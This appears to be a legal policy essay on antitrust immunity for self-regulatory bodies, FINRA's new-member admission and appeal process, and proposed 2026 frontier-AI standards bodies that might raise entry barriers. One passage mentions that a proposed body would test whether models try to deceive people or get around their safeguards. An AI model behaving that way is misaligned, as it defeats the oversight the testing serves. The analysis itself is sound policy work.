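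An AI body's reason for refusing a model would often be as technical as the issues in *Credit Suisse*, though. Suppose the body rejects a model because it helped testers with 12 dangerous tasks when the limit was 10. The developer says the body counted two harmless answers as dangerous to protect its members from competition. If a federal agency has already examined those two answers, a court will probably not want a jury to examine them again. If the members also secretly agreed not to rent computers to the developer, a suit over that agreement has a better chance, because the agreement is not part of the testing that the agency supervises. In *Credit Suisse*, Breyer deliberately did not decide whether securities firms that divided up markets among themselves would be immune.

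### What a clause preserving antitrust law does

Thomas dissented in *Credit Suisse* because both main securities statutes preserve "any and all" other rights and remedies, which he thought plainly included antitrust claims. The majority replied that *Gordon* and *NASD* had already rejected this argument. A clause that names antitrust law is much more effective, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) shows.

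The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to share their networks with new competitors. Verizon, the established company in New York State, had to let competitors send customers' orders through its computer systems. In late 1999 competitors complained that many orders were going unfilled. After state and federal regulators investigated, Verizon paid $3 million to the U.S. Treasury, became liable to its competitors for $10 million, and had to report on its performance. A New York law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T, one of those competitors, then sued Verizon for monopolization.

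Justice Scalia wrote that the regulatory scheme would in some respects have been a good candidate for implied immunity. But Congress had provided that nothing in the Act would "modify, impair, or supersede" the antitrust laws. The law firm could therefore sue, but it lost because its complaint did not describe an antitrust violation. A company acting alone generally has no duty under section 2 of the Sherman Act to help its competitors, and that provision did not create one.

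Scalia also declined to extend section 2 to cover Verizon's conduct. He reasoned that an antitrust suit adds little benefit, and brings the usual risk of mistakes, where a regulator is already preventing and correcting harm to competition. He also declined to apply the "essential facilities" doctrine, under which some lower courts had required monopolists to share what competitors could not do without. He wrote that the doctrine serves no purpose if competitors already have access, as they did under the 1996 Act.

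An entrant excluded by an industry body is in a stronger position than the law firm was. In a footnote, Scalia distinguished the St. Louis railroad terminal and Associated Press cases because they involved competitors acting together. Such agreements raise greater concerns than one company's decision, and a court can correct them without setting prices, by ordering "nondiscriminatory admission to the club". *Trinko* therefore does not protect a group boycott merely because a regulator is active in the industry. But judges may still use its reasoning when they decide how much an antitrust suit would add to an agency's review.

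If Congress wants rejected applicants to keep their right to sue, the statute should mention the antitrust laws by name, because a general clause preserving other remedies did not help the investors in *Credit Suisse*.

### Dentists on a state board

Implied immunity comes from federal statutes. States can also displace competition within their borders, under a doctrine that dates from *Parker v. Brown* (1943). A state legislature may, for example, limit the number of taxis in a city even though an agreement among taxi companies to do the same would be illegal. The doctrine is harder to apply when the state lets people who work in the market make the decision.

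North Carolina dentists began to offer teeth whitening in the 1990s. By 2003, spas and salons offered it too, for less money. Dentists complained to the State Board of Dental Examiners, the state agency that regulated dentistry. ABMP's *NC Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* explains that state law reserved six of the board's eight seats for practising dentists. A dental hygienist and a consumer filled the other two. The board sent 47 official cease-and-desist letters to whitening providers who were not dentists, according to Mintz's *No Active State Supervision, No Antitrust Immunity* (2015).

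The FTC brought an antitrust case against the board and won. The board argued that it was immune because it was part of the state, but six of the nine Supreme Court justices disagreed in *N.C. State Bd. of Dental Exam'rs v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2015). According to McGuireWoods' *Supreme Court Denies Antitrust Shield for NC Dental Board*, a board needs active state supervision to be immune if a "controlling number" of its decision-makers work in the occupation it regulates. North Carolina had not supervised the board's campaign against teeth whiteners at all.

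Epstein Becker Green's *No State Action Antitrust Immunity for North Carolina Dental Board* sets out two conditions that such a board must meet to be immune. It must be carrying out a clearly expressed state policy to displace competition, and the state must actively supervise what it does. Justice Kennedy explained that the supervisor must review the substance of the decision, not just the procedure, and must have the power to veto or change it. The possibility that an official might step in is not enough, and the supervisor cannot be an active participant in the market.

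Suppose a state creates a nine-member board to certify AI models, and five of the members work for established developers. The board refuses to certify a newcomer's model. If a state official only checks that the board held a meeting and recorded the vote, the board will probably not be immune from an antitrust suit. Its claim to immunity is much stronger if an official with no stake in any developer reads the test results and can order the board to issue the certificate.

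Justice Alito argued in dissent that the board was a state agency and that *Parker* required nothing more. He also thought the majority had left states with awkward questions, such as how many practitioners make a "controlling number". The second objection has some merit, because one respected expert can sway a board on which practitioners are a minority. But Alito's rule would let incumbents gain immunity just by persuading a legislature to call their committee a state agency. A cautious state can avoid the question of what number is controlling by supervising any board that includes incumbents.

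The board could also have asked a court to stop the whiteners. A judge would have had to decide whether whitening teeth counted as dentistry, and the whiteners could have answered the board's arguments. By sending its own letters, the board got much of the effect of a court order without persuading anyone outside dentistry.

### When incumbents ask the government to keep an entrant out

The lobbying defence that failed in *Allied Tube* is called petitioning immunity, or the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine. It also covers objecting to a competitor's application before an agency and bringing a lawsuit. It does not cover a "sham", which means using the process itself to hinder a competitor without any real interest in the outcome, as when an incumbent files baseless objections to delay a competitor.

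The Seventh Circuit's *U.S. Futures Exchange v. Board of Trade of the City of Chicago* (2020) involved both petitioning immunity and implied immunity. U.S. Futures Exchange planned an electronic market to compete with the trading floors of established exchanges in Chicago. It applied to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in July 2003 and wanted to open on February 1, 2004, so that traders could move their business before several existing contracts expired. Two incumbents, the Chicago Board of Trade and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, objected and obtained a postponement. U.S. Futures Exchange also complained that an internal rule of the incumbents kept trading volume away from the new market.

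The plaintiff lost on both points. *7th Circ. Upholds Chicago Exchanges' Antitrust Win* (Berg, 2020) reported the court's holding that the First Amendment protected the incumbents' many public comments. The internal rule was immune from antitrust suits because the Commission supervised such rules. The litigation took 15 years, according to Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Nixes Sherman Act Claims Based on the Noerr-Pennington Doctrine*.

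Courts disagree about when an incumbent that files many objections loses its antitrust immunity. The Seventh Circuit requires an entrant to show that every objection was objectively baseless, while several other appeals courts do not, according to Hogan Lovells' *Seventh Circuit deepens the circuit split on the "sham exception" to Noerr-Pennington* (2020). If an incumbent files 30 objections and two are plausible, those two could protect all 30 in the Seventh Circuit. A court elsewhere might find that the incumbent filed all of them to cause delay. An agency that reviews admission decisions should therefore set a firm deadline for objections, because an entrant may have no antitrust remedy for the delay.

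### Damages claims against SROs

Federal appeals courts also protect SROs from private damages claims over regulatory work that the securities laws assign to them. They reason that an SRO doing a regulator's job should have protection similar to a regulator's. In *Barbara v. New York Stock Exchange* (1996), the Second Circuit applied this immunity to a damages claim over the Exchange's disciplinary proceedings against a trading-floor employee. The immunity depends on what the SRO was doing, and it does not cover ordinary commercial activity. In *Weissman v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (2007), the Eleventh Circuit refused to apply it to advertisements that promoted a company's shares. The leading cases mostly concern state-law claims, so the immunity's effect on antitrust damages is less certain. Someone who wants to overturn an SRO's decision can usually appeal to the SEC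 and then to a federal court, but an appeal does not compensate them for business lost in the meantime. A new AI body could ask for the same immunity if a federal statute gave it similar duties, but a voluntary body would have little basis for the claim.

### What this means for three forms of AI body

No court has applied these doctrines to an AI body, and much would depend on the wording of any statute. A body that developers set up on their own, without government oversight, would be the easiest to sue. It could claim petitioning immunity for advising Congress, but not for refusing to certify a model.

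A federal charter with agency review would bring the body much closer to the NASD. The charter might also face a constitutional challenge, because courts limit how much government power Congress can give to private organizations. In a paper abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas sees a serious argument for delegating substantial authority to private experts, but warns that self-regulation has a history of recurring failures and constitutional barriers. Letting an agency overturn the body's decisions would help answer the constitutional objection, but it would also strengthen the case for implied immunity. Congress could give entrants both protections by requiring agency review and expressly preserving antitrust law.

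The table applies the cases to each form of body. Its entries are inferences, not settled law, and cover only bodies that Congress has not expressly exempted from antitrust law.

| Form of AI body | Likely immunity | Entrant's remedy | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely private | None for refusing members or certificates. Petitioning immunity for lobbying the government. | An antitrust suit for treble damages and an injunction. | The entrant usually has to prove market power and harm to competition, and may run out of money first. |
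| Federal charter, with agency review of each refusal | Probably implied immunity for refusals that the agency really reviews, unless the charter preserves antitrust law. Possibly immunity from damages as well. | An appeal to the agency and then to a federal court, probably without damages. | The agency may defer to the body or decide too late. A court may also find that the charter gives a private body too much power. |
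| State-chartered | State-action immunity if the state has clearly chosen to displace competition and, where incumbents control the body, a disinterested official reviews the substance of its refusals. | An appeal under state law if the body is immune, and a federal antitrust suit if it is not. | An official who knows little about AI may approve whatever the body decides, which would harm entrants and put the immunity at risk. |

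## How FINRA admits a new member, step by step

FINRA is the most useful working example of a chartered body whose refusals a federal agency can overturn. If eight people in Denver want to open a brokerage that sells municipal bonds to wealthy customers, their firm cannot deal with the public until FINRA admits it.

### Filing the application

The founders apply on Form NMA (new member application). FINRA's *1013. New Member Application and Interview* lists 18 items they must file, including the form itself. The most demanding is a detailed business plan. It must include a balance sheet and a calculation of the firm's net capital (roughly, the liquid funds left after its debts), both no more than 30 days old. It must also include a monthly forecast of income and expenses for the first year, a list of the securities the firm will sell, a description of how it will find customers, and a copy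 of any lease.

The founders must also submit their contracts with banks and other suppliers, the names of everyone funding the firm, and written procedures for supervising staff. They must disclose past regulatory actions, customer complaints and dismissals for cause, unless these are already in the industry's central registration database.

Under the scale FINRA adopted in 2012, the application fee ranged from $7,500 for the smallest firms to $55,000 for the largest, though FINRA has revised its fees since. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-23* (2018) reported a survey of members in which the fee made up about 20% of what a new applicant spent on a full review. Outside help, such as lawyers and consultants, accounted for about 35%, and the applicant's own staff time and technology for another 35%. On those averages, a firm that paid a $7,500 fee would have spent about $37,500 in total, not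 counting the capital it needed to open.

Staff first check whether the application is complete enough to review. According to FINRA's *After You Apply*, founders have five days to fix any serious gap. If they miss that deadline, FINRA rejects the application, treats it as never filed, and refunds the fee less $500. Founders who withdraw within 30 days of filing get the same refund, and those who withdraw later get nothing back.

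FINRA introduced a new version of the form on April 15, 2026, and planned to retire the old one on July 15. InvestmentNews' *FINRA streamlines new member application process* (2026) reported that the new form makes documents easier to upload, links to the relevant rules, and puts document requests at the start of each section. The admission rules did not change. FINRA expects the new form to reduce follow-up requests, each of which can add weeks to the review.

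### The fourteen admission standards

Staff judge the application against fourteen standards in FINRA's *1014. Department Decision*. Three concern the paperwork: the application must be complete and accurate (standard 1), the firm and its people must hold the necessary licences (2), and the documents must be consistent with securities law (14).

A person can take a qualification exam only if a member or an applicant sponsors them, so a founder without a current qualification may have to wait until the firm has applied, when the deadlines are already running. FINRA's *Standards for Admission* warns that someone who needs several exams may run out of time, and must ask for an extension in writing to prevent the application from lapsing.

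Under Standards 3 and 13, staff ask whether the firm and its people can comply with the law, and whether FINRA has any information suggesting that they might evade it. Some events, such as a regulator's past action against a founder or an unpaid award to a customer, create a presumption that FINRA should deny the application. The founders can overcome this presumption by showing that they still meet every standard.

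Standards 7 and 8 deal with money. The SEC's minimum net capital ranges from $5,000 to more than $1 million, depending on the business, and FINRA can require more. FINRA considers, among other things, whether the firm could cover a year of expenses beyond its income. If the Denver founders expect to spend $60,000 a month, and staff believe the firm can count on only $35,000 a month in revenue, the shortfall is $300,000 over the year.

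Under standards 4, 5 and 6, the firm must have the business relationships, premises and computer systems to carry out its plan. The remaining four cover internal controls (9), supervision (10), records (11) and training (12). Each supervisor should have at least one year of direct experience in the area they will supervise, or two years of related experience. FINRA tells applicants that it will deny any application that does not meet this requirement.

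Most of these standards would make sense even if the applicant had no competitors, but two deserve more suspicion. Standard 4 requires the applicant to have arrangements with the outside firms its business plan depends on. A small brokerage usually depends on a clearing firm, which settles its trades and holds its customers' securities. Many clearing firms are established FINRA members or belong to groups that sell securities. If they agreed not to serve the Denver firm, FINRA's staff could reject it even though no member had handled the application. The founders' remedy would then be a boycott claim against the clearing firms.

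Standard 9 requires controls "consistent with practices and standards regularly employed" in the securities business. A conventional bond dealer can easily meet this standard, but a new kind of business may have no regular practice to follow. FINRA softens the standard by taking the nature of the proposed business into account. It also accepts some substitutes. For example, an applicant without the usual barrier between its research and trading staff can try to show that another control works about as well.

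### The interview and the 180-day limit

Every new applicant must attend an interview, at which staff review the standards with the founders. If staff intend to base the decision on information from other sources, such as a complaint from a former employer, they must also give the founders that information. If it arrives after the interview, staff must send it promptly with an explanation. In 1959, Harold Silver asked the New York Stock Exchange for similar information, but the exchange did not provide it.

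FINRA is supposed to decide within 180 days. If the founders file on January 4, 2027, staff have until February 3 to ask for missing information, and the founders then have 60 days, until April 4, to supply it. The interview should follow within 60 days, by June 3, and the decision within 30 days after that, by July 3. If everyone uses the full time allowed, these steps take exactly 180 days, which leaves no time for a second request. But staff can make as many further requests as they need, and the founders normally have 30 days to answer each.

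If staff miss the limit, the founders can write to FINRA's board, but they do not become members automatically. The board has seven days to order staff either to decide immediately or to show good cause for more time. It can then extend the limit by up to 90 days, to 270 in total. The founders can also agree in writing to any later date. They may feel they have to, because staff who still lack information can deny the application for failing standard 1.

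The 180-day deadline also depends on when the count starts. In FINRA's *In the Matter of the Request for Review Filed by Firm A* (2026), an appeal over a change of ownership at an existing member, the firm applied on October 18, 2024. Staff calculated their deadline from December 3, when they considered the application substantially complete. They denied it on June 18, 2025, 197 days after that date and 243 days after the firm applied. The rules for existing members differ in some details but contain the same 180-day limit.

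An application can also lapse, or end without a decision on its merits, if the applicant misses a deadline. This happens when the applicant fails to return documents on time or lets a scheduled exam expire, unless it shows good cause. FINRA keeps the fee, and the applicant must start again.

### Approval, restrictions or denial

If the firm meets all fourteen standards, staff must admit it. Under the standards, they cannot refuse it on the grounds that the market already has enough bond dealers or that existing firms would lose customers.

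If the firm fails a standard, staff can deny the application or approve it with restrictions. FINRA's *Membership Decision* gives the example of a firm that wants to make markets in many stocks, which means standing ready to buy and sell them. Staff with doubts about its capital or its traders might approve it for fewer stocks. A restriction must address a specific concern, and staff must explain in writing how it does. If they deny the application, they must explain why in detail and name the standard the applicant failed.

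Approval takes effect only when the founders sign a membership agreement, which sets out what business the firm may do. They have 25 days to sign it, and signing does not waive their right to appeal a restriction. The Denver firm could therefore open with a limited business and earn money while it challenges the limits, whereas a firm that FINRA has denied cannot open while it appeals.

### Three levels of appeal

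The founders appeal first to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee that also hears disciplinary appeals. FINRA's *1015. Review by National Adjudicatory Council* requires staff to send the founders the documents behind the decision within ten days. The founders can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and present exhibits. A panel of two or more people holds the hearing and recommends a decision to the full council, which can uphold, change or reverse the staff's decision, or send it back with instructions. FINRA's board can also choose to review the case.

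The applicant can appeal next to the SEC, and finally to a federal court of appeals. The court can correct legal errors, but under the Exchange Act it must accept the SEC's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. The Denver founders would therefore have a poor chance of persuading the court to reassess whether their supervisors had enough experience.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
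| Appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council | 25 days after the staff's decision |
| Hearing, if the applicant wants one | Within 45 days of the request |
| Panel's recommendation to the council | Within 60 days after the hearing |
| Appeal to the SEC | 30 days after notice of FINRA's final decision |
| SEC's decision | No fixed statutory deadline |
| Petition to a federal court of appeals | 60 days after the SEC's order |

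The 45-day hearing deadline is unrealistic. FINRA admitted in 2018 that most hearings took place well after it, and proposed doubling it to 90 days. Firm A waited almost a year for its result.

Firm A is a small brokerage that serves only institutions. Its ultimate owner, a foreign company, agreed in October 2024 to merge into another. FINRA's staff forbade the ownership change during their review because they did not yet have enough information about the new owner. The foreign companies merged anyway in March 2025, and in June staff denied the application under standards 3 and 13. On June 15, 2026, the council rejected both grounds and told staff to approve the change, after considering whether any restrictions were appropriate.

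The case shows that the council sometimes overrules the staff, but an appeal would be expensive for a newcomer. Firm A remained a FINRA member throughout, whereas the Denver founders would have spent the same year paying rent with no customers. A denial takes effect as soon as staff serve it, and FINRA's *Membership Decision and Appeals* says that an appeal to the SEC does not suspend it unless the SEC orders otherwise.

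### What keeps incumbents from deciding

FINRA's staff decide on applications. The rules give other brokerages no vote and no stage at which to file objections like those the Chicago exchanges filed against U.S. Futures Exchange. While a case is pending, FINRA also restricts private communications about it between the applicant and the people involved in deciding it. FINRA has a procedure for removing a council member or governor with a conflict of interest.

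Section 15A of the Exchange Act requires FINRA's rules to let any registered broker or dealer join, with some exceptions. FINRA may refuse a firm that falls short on finances, operations, training, experience or competence. It may also refuse a firm that has behaved unethically and seems likely to do so again, or one that is disqualified under the statute for a serious violation. It may not refuse a broker because it also does other types of business, which would matter to an online bank or a software company that wanted to sell bonds.

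Section 15A also requires a fair procedure, including notice of the specific grounds for refusal and a chance to answer them. It prohibits rules that burden competition more than "necessary or appropriate" for the purposes of the Act. When FINRA proposes a rule, it must publish a statement about the effect on competition, and the public can comment to the SEC.

One such proposal treated newcomers more strictly than existing members. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2019), FINRA asked to presume that it should deny any new applicant with a pending arbitration claim, typically a customer's demand for compensation. Existing members would not face that presumption when they applied to change their business. FINRA worried that new firms would hire brokers who owed customers money and never pay the claims. FINRA found that the presumption would have covered 13 of 317 applications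 from 2015 to 2017.

The rule took effect in September 2020. It probably excludes few good firms, because an applicant can overcome the presumption with insurance, money in escrow or a lawyer's opinion that the claim is worthless. But a claim can come to nothing. Of the claims behind those 13 applications, seven came from customers, who later withdrew three of them. FINRA also made some existing members consult staff before they expand, but an entrant could still fairly ask why a pending claim counts more heavily against it than against an incumbent that hires the same broker.

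The SEC's power to review refusals is the strongest protection against incumbents. FINRA must report each denial of membership to the SEC under section 19(d), and the SEC can review it on its own initiative or at the applicant's request. To uphold a denial, the SEC must find under section 19(f) that FINRA's stated grounds are true, that the denial followed FINRA's rules, and that both the rules and the way FINRA applied them are consistent with the Act. If the SEC cannot make those findings, or if the denial places an unnecessary burden on competition, it must cancel the denial and order FINRA to admit the firm.

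Congress added this test in 1975, twelve years after Justice Goldberg complained in *Silver* that nothing in the Act performed the antitrust function. The test partly addresses his complaint, because a refused firm can now raise harm to competition before the SEC. This also strengthens any claim by FINRA to implied immunity. However, the SEC can still uphold a refusal that hurts competition if the refusal serves the securities laws well enough, and it cannot award treble damages.

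Members have more influence over FINRA's general policy than over individual applications. They pay most of its costs through fees, elect some of its governors and sit on its advisory committees. FINRA's by-laws require public governors, who come from outside the industry, to outnumber industry governors, and reserve industry seats for both small and large firms. People from outside the industry also outnumber industry members on the National Adjudicatory Council. But FINRA's rule does not require the panel that hears an appeal to include anyone from outside the industry. Two people from brokerage firms could therefore hear the Denver founders' case, although the full council would then have to approve the result.

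With a public majority on the board, a rule meant to protect incumbents would need support from people who do not stand to gain from it. Public members may still misunderstand a technical dispute or accept the industry's view of it.

### How many firms get in

FINRA received 125 new-member applications in 2017. Its 2018 notice gives the average processing time that year as 117 days in one passage and 120 in another. The average had been 213 days in 2012, well over the 180-day limit. FINRA credited the improvement to a fast track for simple, low-risk applications, which it introduced in 2013 and used for 28% of new applicants in 2017. These averages include applications with any outcome. A few very long reviews may have raised them, which is hard to check because FINRA did not give a median.

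The notice also proposed cutting the limit from 180 days to 150 and the number of standards from fourteen to ten. FINRA was still working on the wider changes in 2021, and its June 2026 decision in Firm A's case applied the old standards and time limit.

The share of applicants that succeed is unclear. FINRA reported receiving 317 applications from 2015 to 2017, but not how many were approved, denied, withdrawn or rejected, or how many lapsed. Its annual figures show that 338 firms joined in those three years, which makes mass rejection unlikely. The two figures do not give an approval rate, because some firms that joined in 2015 must have applied in 2014, and the counts may not cover exactly the same firms.

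FINRA had 5,026 member firms at the end of 2006 (FINRA, *Statistics*) and 3,184 at the end of 2025 (FINRA, 2026). More firms left than joined every year over that period.

| Year | Firms joining | Firms leaving | Members at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 247 | 327 | 5,026 |
| 2010 | 189 | 329 | 4,577 |
| 2015 | 119 | 244 | 3,943 |
| 2020 | 128 | 210 | 3,435 |
| 2025 | 98 | 163 | 3,184 |

All 98 firms that joined FINRA in 2025 entered as small firms, which FINRA defines as those with 150 or fewer registered representatives (AltsWire, *Dual registration hits majority among FINRA reps in 2026 snapshot*, 2026). The median member had been in business for 20.2 years in 2025, up from 15.4 in 2015, which suggests that newcomers are replacing old firms more slowly than they used to.

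FINRA (2026) attributes the growing concentration to competition, the cost of technology, retiring owners and regulatory costs. None of these is evidence that incumbents block applications, though regulatory costs burden small firms more. The number of investment advisers that are not also FINRA brokerages rose from 29,080 in 2016 to 32,263 in 2025. The SEC or the states regulate these firms, which do not have to join FINRA. Some founders may have chosen that business partly to avoid FINRA, but the comparison with brokerages is weak evidence of this on its own, because customers have also moved from paying commissions to paying for advice.

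### Do delay and withdrawal take the place of denial?

Applicants sometimes complain that FINRA rarely needs to deny anyone, because it can keep asking questions until they give up. An applicant that withdraws gets no written reasons and has no decision to appeal. If it reapplies, FINRA requires a new application, fee, registration number and name for the proposed firm.

FINRA's own figures give the complaint some support. In the 2019 filing, it described 44 applications from existing members to acquire or transfer assets while customers had claims pending against the transferring firm or its staff. FINRA approved 34 and denied none. The other ten were withdrawn or rejected as incomplete. It also found one new applicant linked to an unpaid customer award, and that firm withdrew its application.

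FINRA had real reason to worry about customers in these cases, and all 44 applications came from firms that were already members. A firm may also withdraw because staff have shown it a serious problem, which saves everyone time. But the figures show that an applicant can fail without receiving a denial, so anyone judging an admissions body should ask for its withdrawals and lapses as well as its refusals.

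In June 2019, between 35 and 40 companies that worked with digital assets had applied to become brokerages and none had won approval, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by The Block (2019). FXStreet's *FINRA holds off approvals for crypto startups waiting for the SEC's guidance* (2019) reported that some had waited more than a year. The Wealth Advisor described talk of an "unofficial moratorium" and a suspicion that the SEC had told FINRA to hold the applications back. It also noted that FINRA had earlier cleared four trading systems to list digital assets.

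FINRA's spokesman, Ray Pellecchia, replied that the applications raised "new, complex issues" that FINRA was working through (Anderson, 2019, *Crypto Startups Face Regulatory Logjam*). This was a reasonable answer in 2019. A brokerage must keep its customers' securities safe, and regulators were unsure how a firm could prove that it controlled a digital asset that anyone with the right password-like key could move. It was also unclear whether the federal scheme that compensates customers for missing securities would cover these assets. SEC and FINRA staff published a joint statement on the problem that July.

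Approval took much longer for a firm that could hold such assets for customers. FINRA approved Prometheum as a special-purpose broker-dealer for digital assets on May 17, 2023, according to Blockworks. Republican members of Congress suspected that the timing was meant to show that no new legislation was needed. In a letter that August, the House Financial Services Committee (2023) asked FINRA how many similar applications were still pending and who had filed them. SEC and FINRA staff withdrew the 2019 statement in May 2025, according to FINRA's *Member Firms' Nexus to Crypto*.

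None of this shows that established brokerages used FINRA to keep out competitors. More likely, FINRA's staff would not approve a business until the SEC had settled what the law required of it. But the year's delay hurt applicants as much as if it had been deliberate, and it helped incumbents whether or not they had asked for it.

The 180-day limit did not prevent these delays. Applicants who waited more than a year had probably agreed to extensions, or had withdrawn and applied again. They could have demanded a decision from FINRA's board, but staff who were still unsure about custody could then have denied the application under one of the fourteen standards. A denial would have given them written reasons and a right to go to the SEC, but a firm that hoped to be first in line when the rules became clear might reasonably have preferred to wait.

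### Removing a firm before the SEC has reviewed the decision

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (November 2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., gave existing members better protection against immediate exclusion than new applicants have.

In 2022 a FINRA hearing panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine, a Utah brokerage, for misusing customers' money and told it to stop certain practices in the meantime. FINRA later accused Alpine of violating that order thousands of times and began a faster proceeding to expel it. An expulsion in that proceeding would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. Alpine sued, arguing that the Constitution does not let a private organization exercise so much government power.

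The court agreed with Alpine on one narrow point, holding that it was likely to succeed in arguing that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body may help enforce federal law if a government agency supervises it and has the final say. But a brokerage that FINRA expels must stop trading at once, and may have lost its customers and staff by the time the SEC rules on its appeal. The court let FINRA continue the proceeding, provided that any expulsion waited for the SEC's review.

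The ruling was preliminary, and the court did not decide whether FINRA as a whole is constitutional. Judge Walker wrote separately that he would have stopped the proceeding itself. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

FINRA changed its rules the same month. According to PolicyRisk's *FINRA Pauses Broker Expulsions for SEC's Thorough Review Process*, an expulsion or cancellation of membership now takes effect only after the 30 days for an appeal to the SEC have passed or, if the firm appeals, after the SEC has finished its review. The same applies when FINRA decides that a firm with a disqualifying violation may not remain a member. PolicyRisk's *FINRA gives brokers a fighting chance against instant bans* describes a shorter delay in some other eligibility cases, which gives the applicant time to ask the SEC for a stay.

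*Alpine* helps the Denver founders less than it helps an expelled firm. Suspending an expulsion lets a firm continue its existing business, but suspending a denial would not make the founders members. They would need an order admitting them, at least temporarily, and the SEC has good reason to hesitate to issue one before anyone has finished checking whether customers' money would be safe with them. As a result, a newcomer with a clean record cannot start trading while it appeals, even though an incumbent that FINRA has found to have misused customers' money can keep trading during its own appeal.

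## The AI industry bodies proposed in 2026 and how they could raise entry barriers

Federal law requires FINRA to admit any qualified broker, and the SEC can reverse a refusal. The AI bodies that people compared to FINRA in 2026 had no such rules by early December, and none of them seems to have started operating. But their backers had described them in enough detail to show where a new developer might have trouble entering the market.

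### A standards body with a threshold

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. Under his July plan, the body would choose a set of benchmarks, decide what scores make a model "Frontier-class", and update both as models improve. At first, developers would voluntarily share Frontier-class models with the body for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, these models would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States. Hassabis suggested that the rule could also cover foreign and open-weight models. Models below the threshold, such as those from startups or universities, would be exempt.

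The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. It would revise the tests often, perhaps every quarter. The body would consult frontier developers on the first tests, but later it would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. The industry would provide most of the money. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but the plan does not give the number of seats.

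The heads of the two other leading labs also wanted outside testing but disagreed about who should have the final say. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that, from its first day, could block a release. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies. Under Amodei's plan, the government would be the one blocking a developer's release, so antitrust law would have little to do with the refusal itself.

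### The government's version

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that set up federal reviews of the most advanced AI models, lasting up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reported that developers could choose whether to take part. The framework for the reviews was still secret in September, when advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). This secrecy favours developers that have already been through a review, because they know what the reviewers asked for.

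The administration also considered a regulator much closer to FINRA. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the proposal, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it in July. The regulator would report to the SEC, and both technology companies and Wall Street firms would help set its standards. The leading labs had reason to like the idea, because in June US export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had significantly changed a model at the government's request. Both companies called the government's actions excessive. The proposal's backers had not made clear which tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it, or what the SEC would do.

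The labs' hopes for a federally supervised body faded when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

### The plan without the government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then went ahead on their own. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they had been discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for joint testing and auditing in September.

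According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's later report, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the government's version of the plan. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards within the industry before it became more involved.

The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and work out how developers should keep the safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided who could join or whether the Authority would test models itself, which a Commerce Department office already does to some extent.

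The Authority would decide which models needed assessment. Its planners did not expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, but if those developers' models became capable enough, they could later be subject to standards that three of their competitors had already written. According to 李, some people feared that the Authority would become an entry barrier and that open-source developers in particular would struggle to take part in setting its standards.

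The group had discussed former officials such as Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar for the top posts, and safety researchers such as Beth Barnes as scientific adviser, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. The plan was to open by early 2027, but by early December the three companies had apparently not announced a board, membership rules or an opening date.

The same three companies and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, which works on AI safety. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, its board consists of representatives of its member organizations. A new industry body might end up with a similar board if nobody plans it carefully. Such a board is reasonable for a research group that a developer can do without, but it would be a serious problem if it decided whether a competitor could release a model.

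### Who writes the standards under the September accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29. They promised to set up internal safety controls, have an outside auditor assess those controls, and form board committees to read the results. Trump predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but under the accord each company mostly polices itself.

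Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg drafted the accord and Huang helped gather support for it. Both executives had reportedly opposed a new regulator, and the accord is a voluntary alternative to one. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it.

Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signatories agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of that month. They also promised to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

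None of this binds a developer that did not sign. But the accord raises the possibility of turning its steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If Congress copied the signatories' own standards, a developer founded in 2027 would have to meet rules that six established companies had written to suit themselves. And if customers or a later law accepted only auditors certified by the Authority, the Authority's three founders could influence who was allowed to inspect their competitors.

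### Why incumbents might accept a rule that costs them money

Companies may ask for rules that raise their own costs because they can profit if the rules raise their competitors' costs by more, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). This can work even if the competitors stay in the market, because when they charge more or sell less, the company that asked for the rules can raise its own price.

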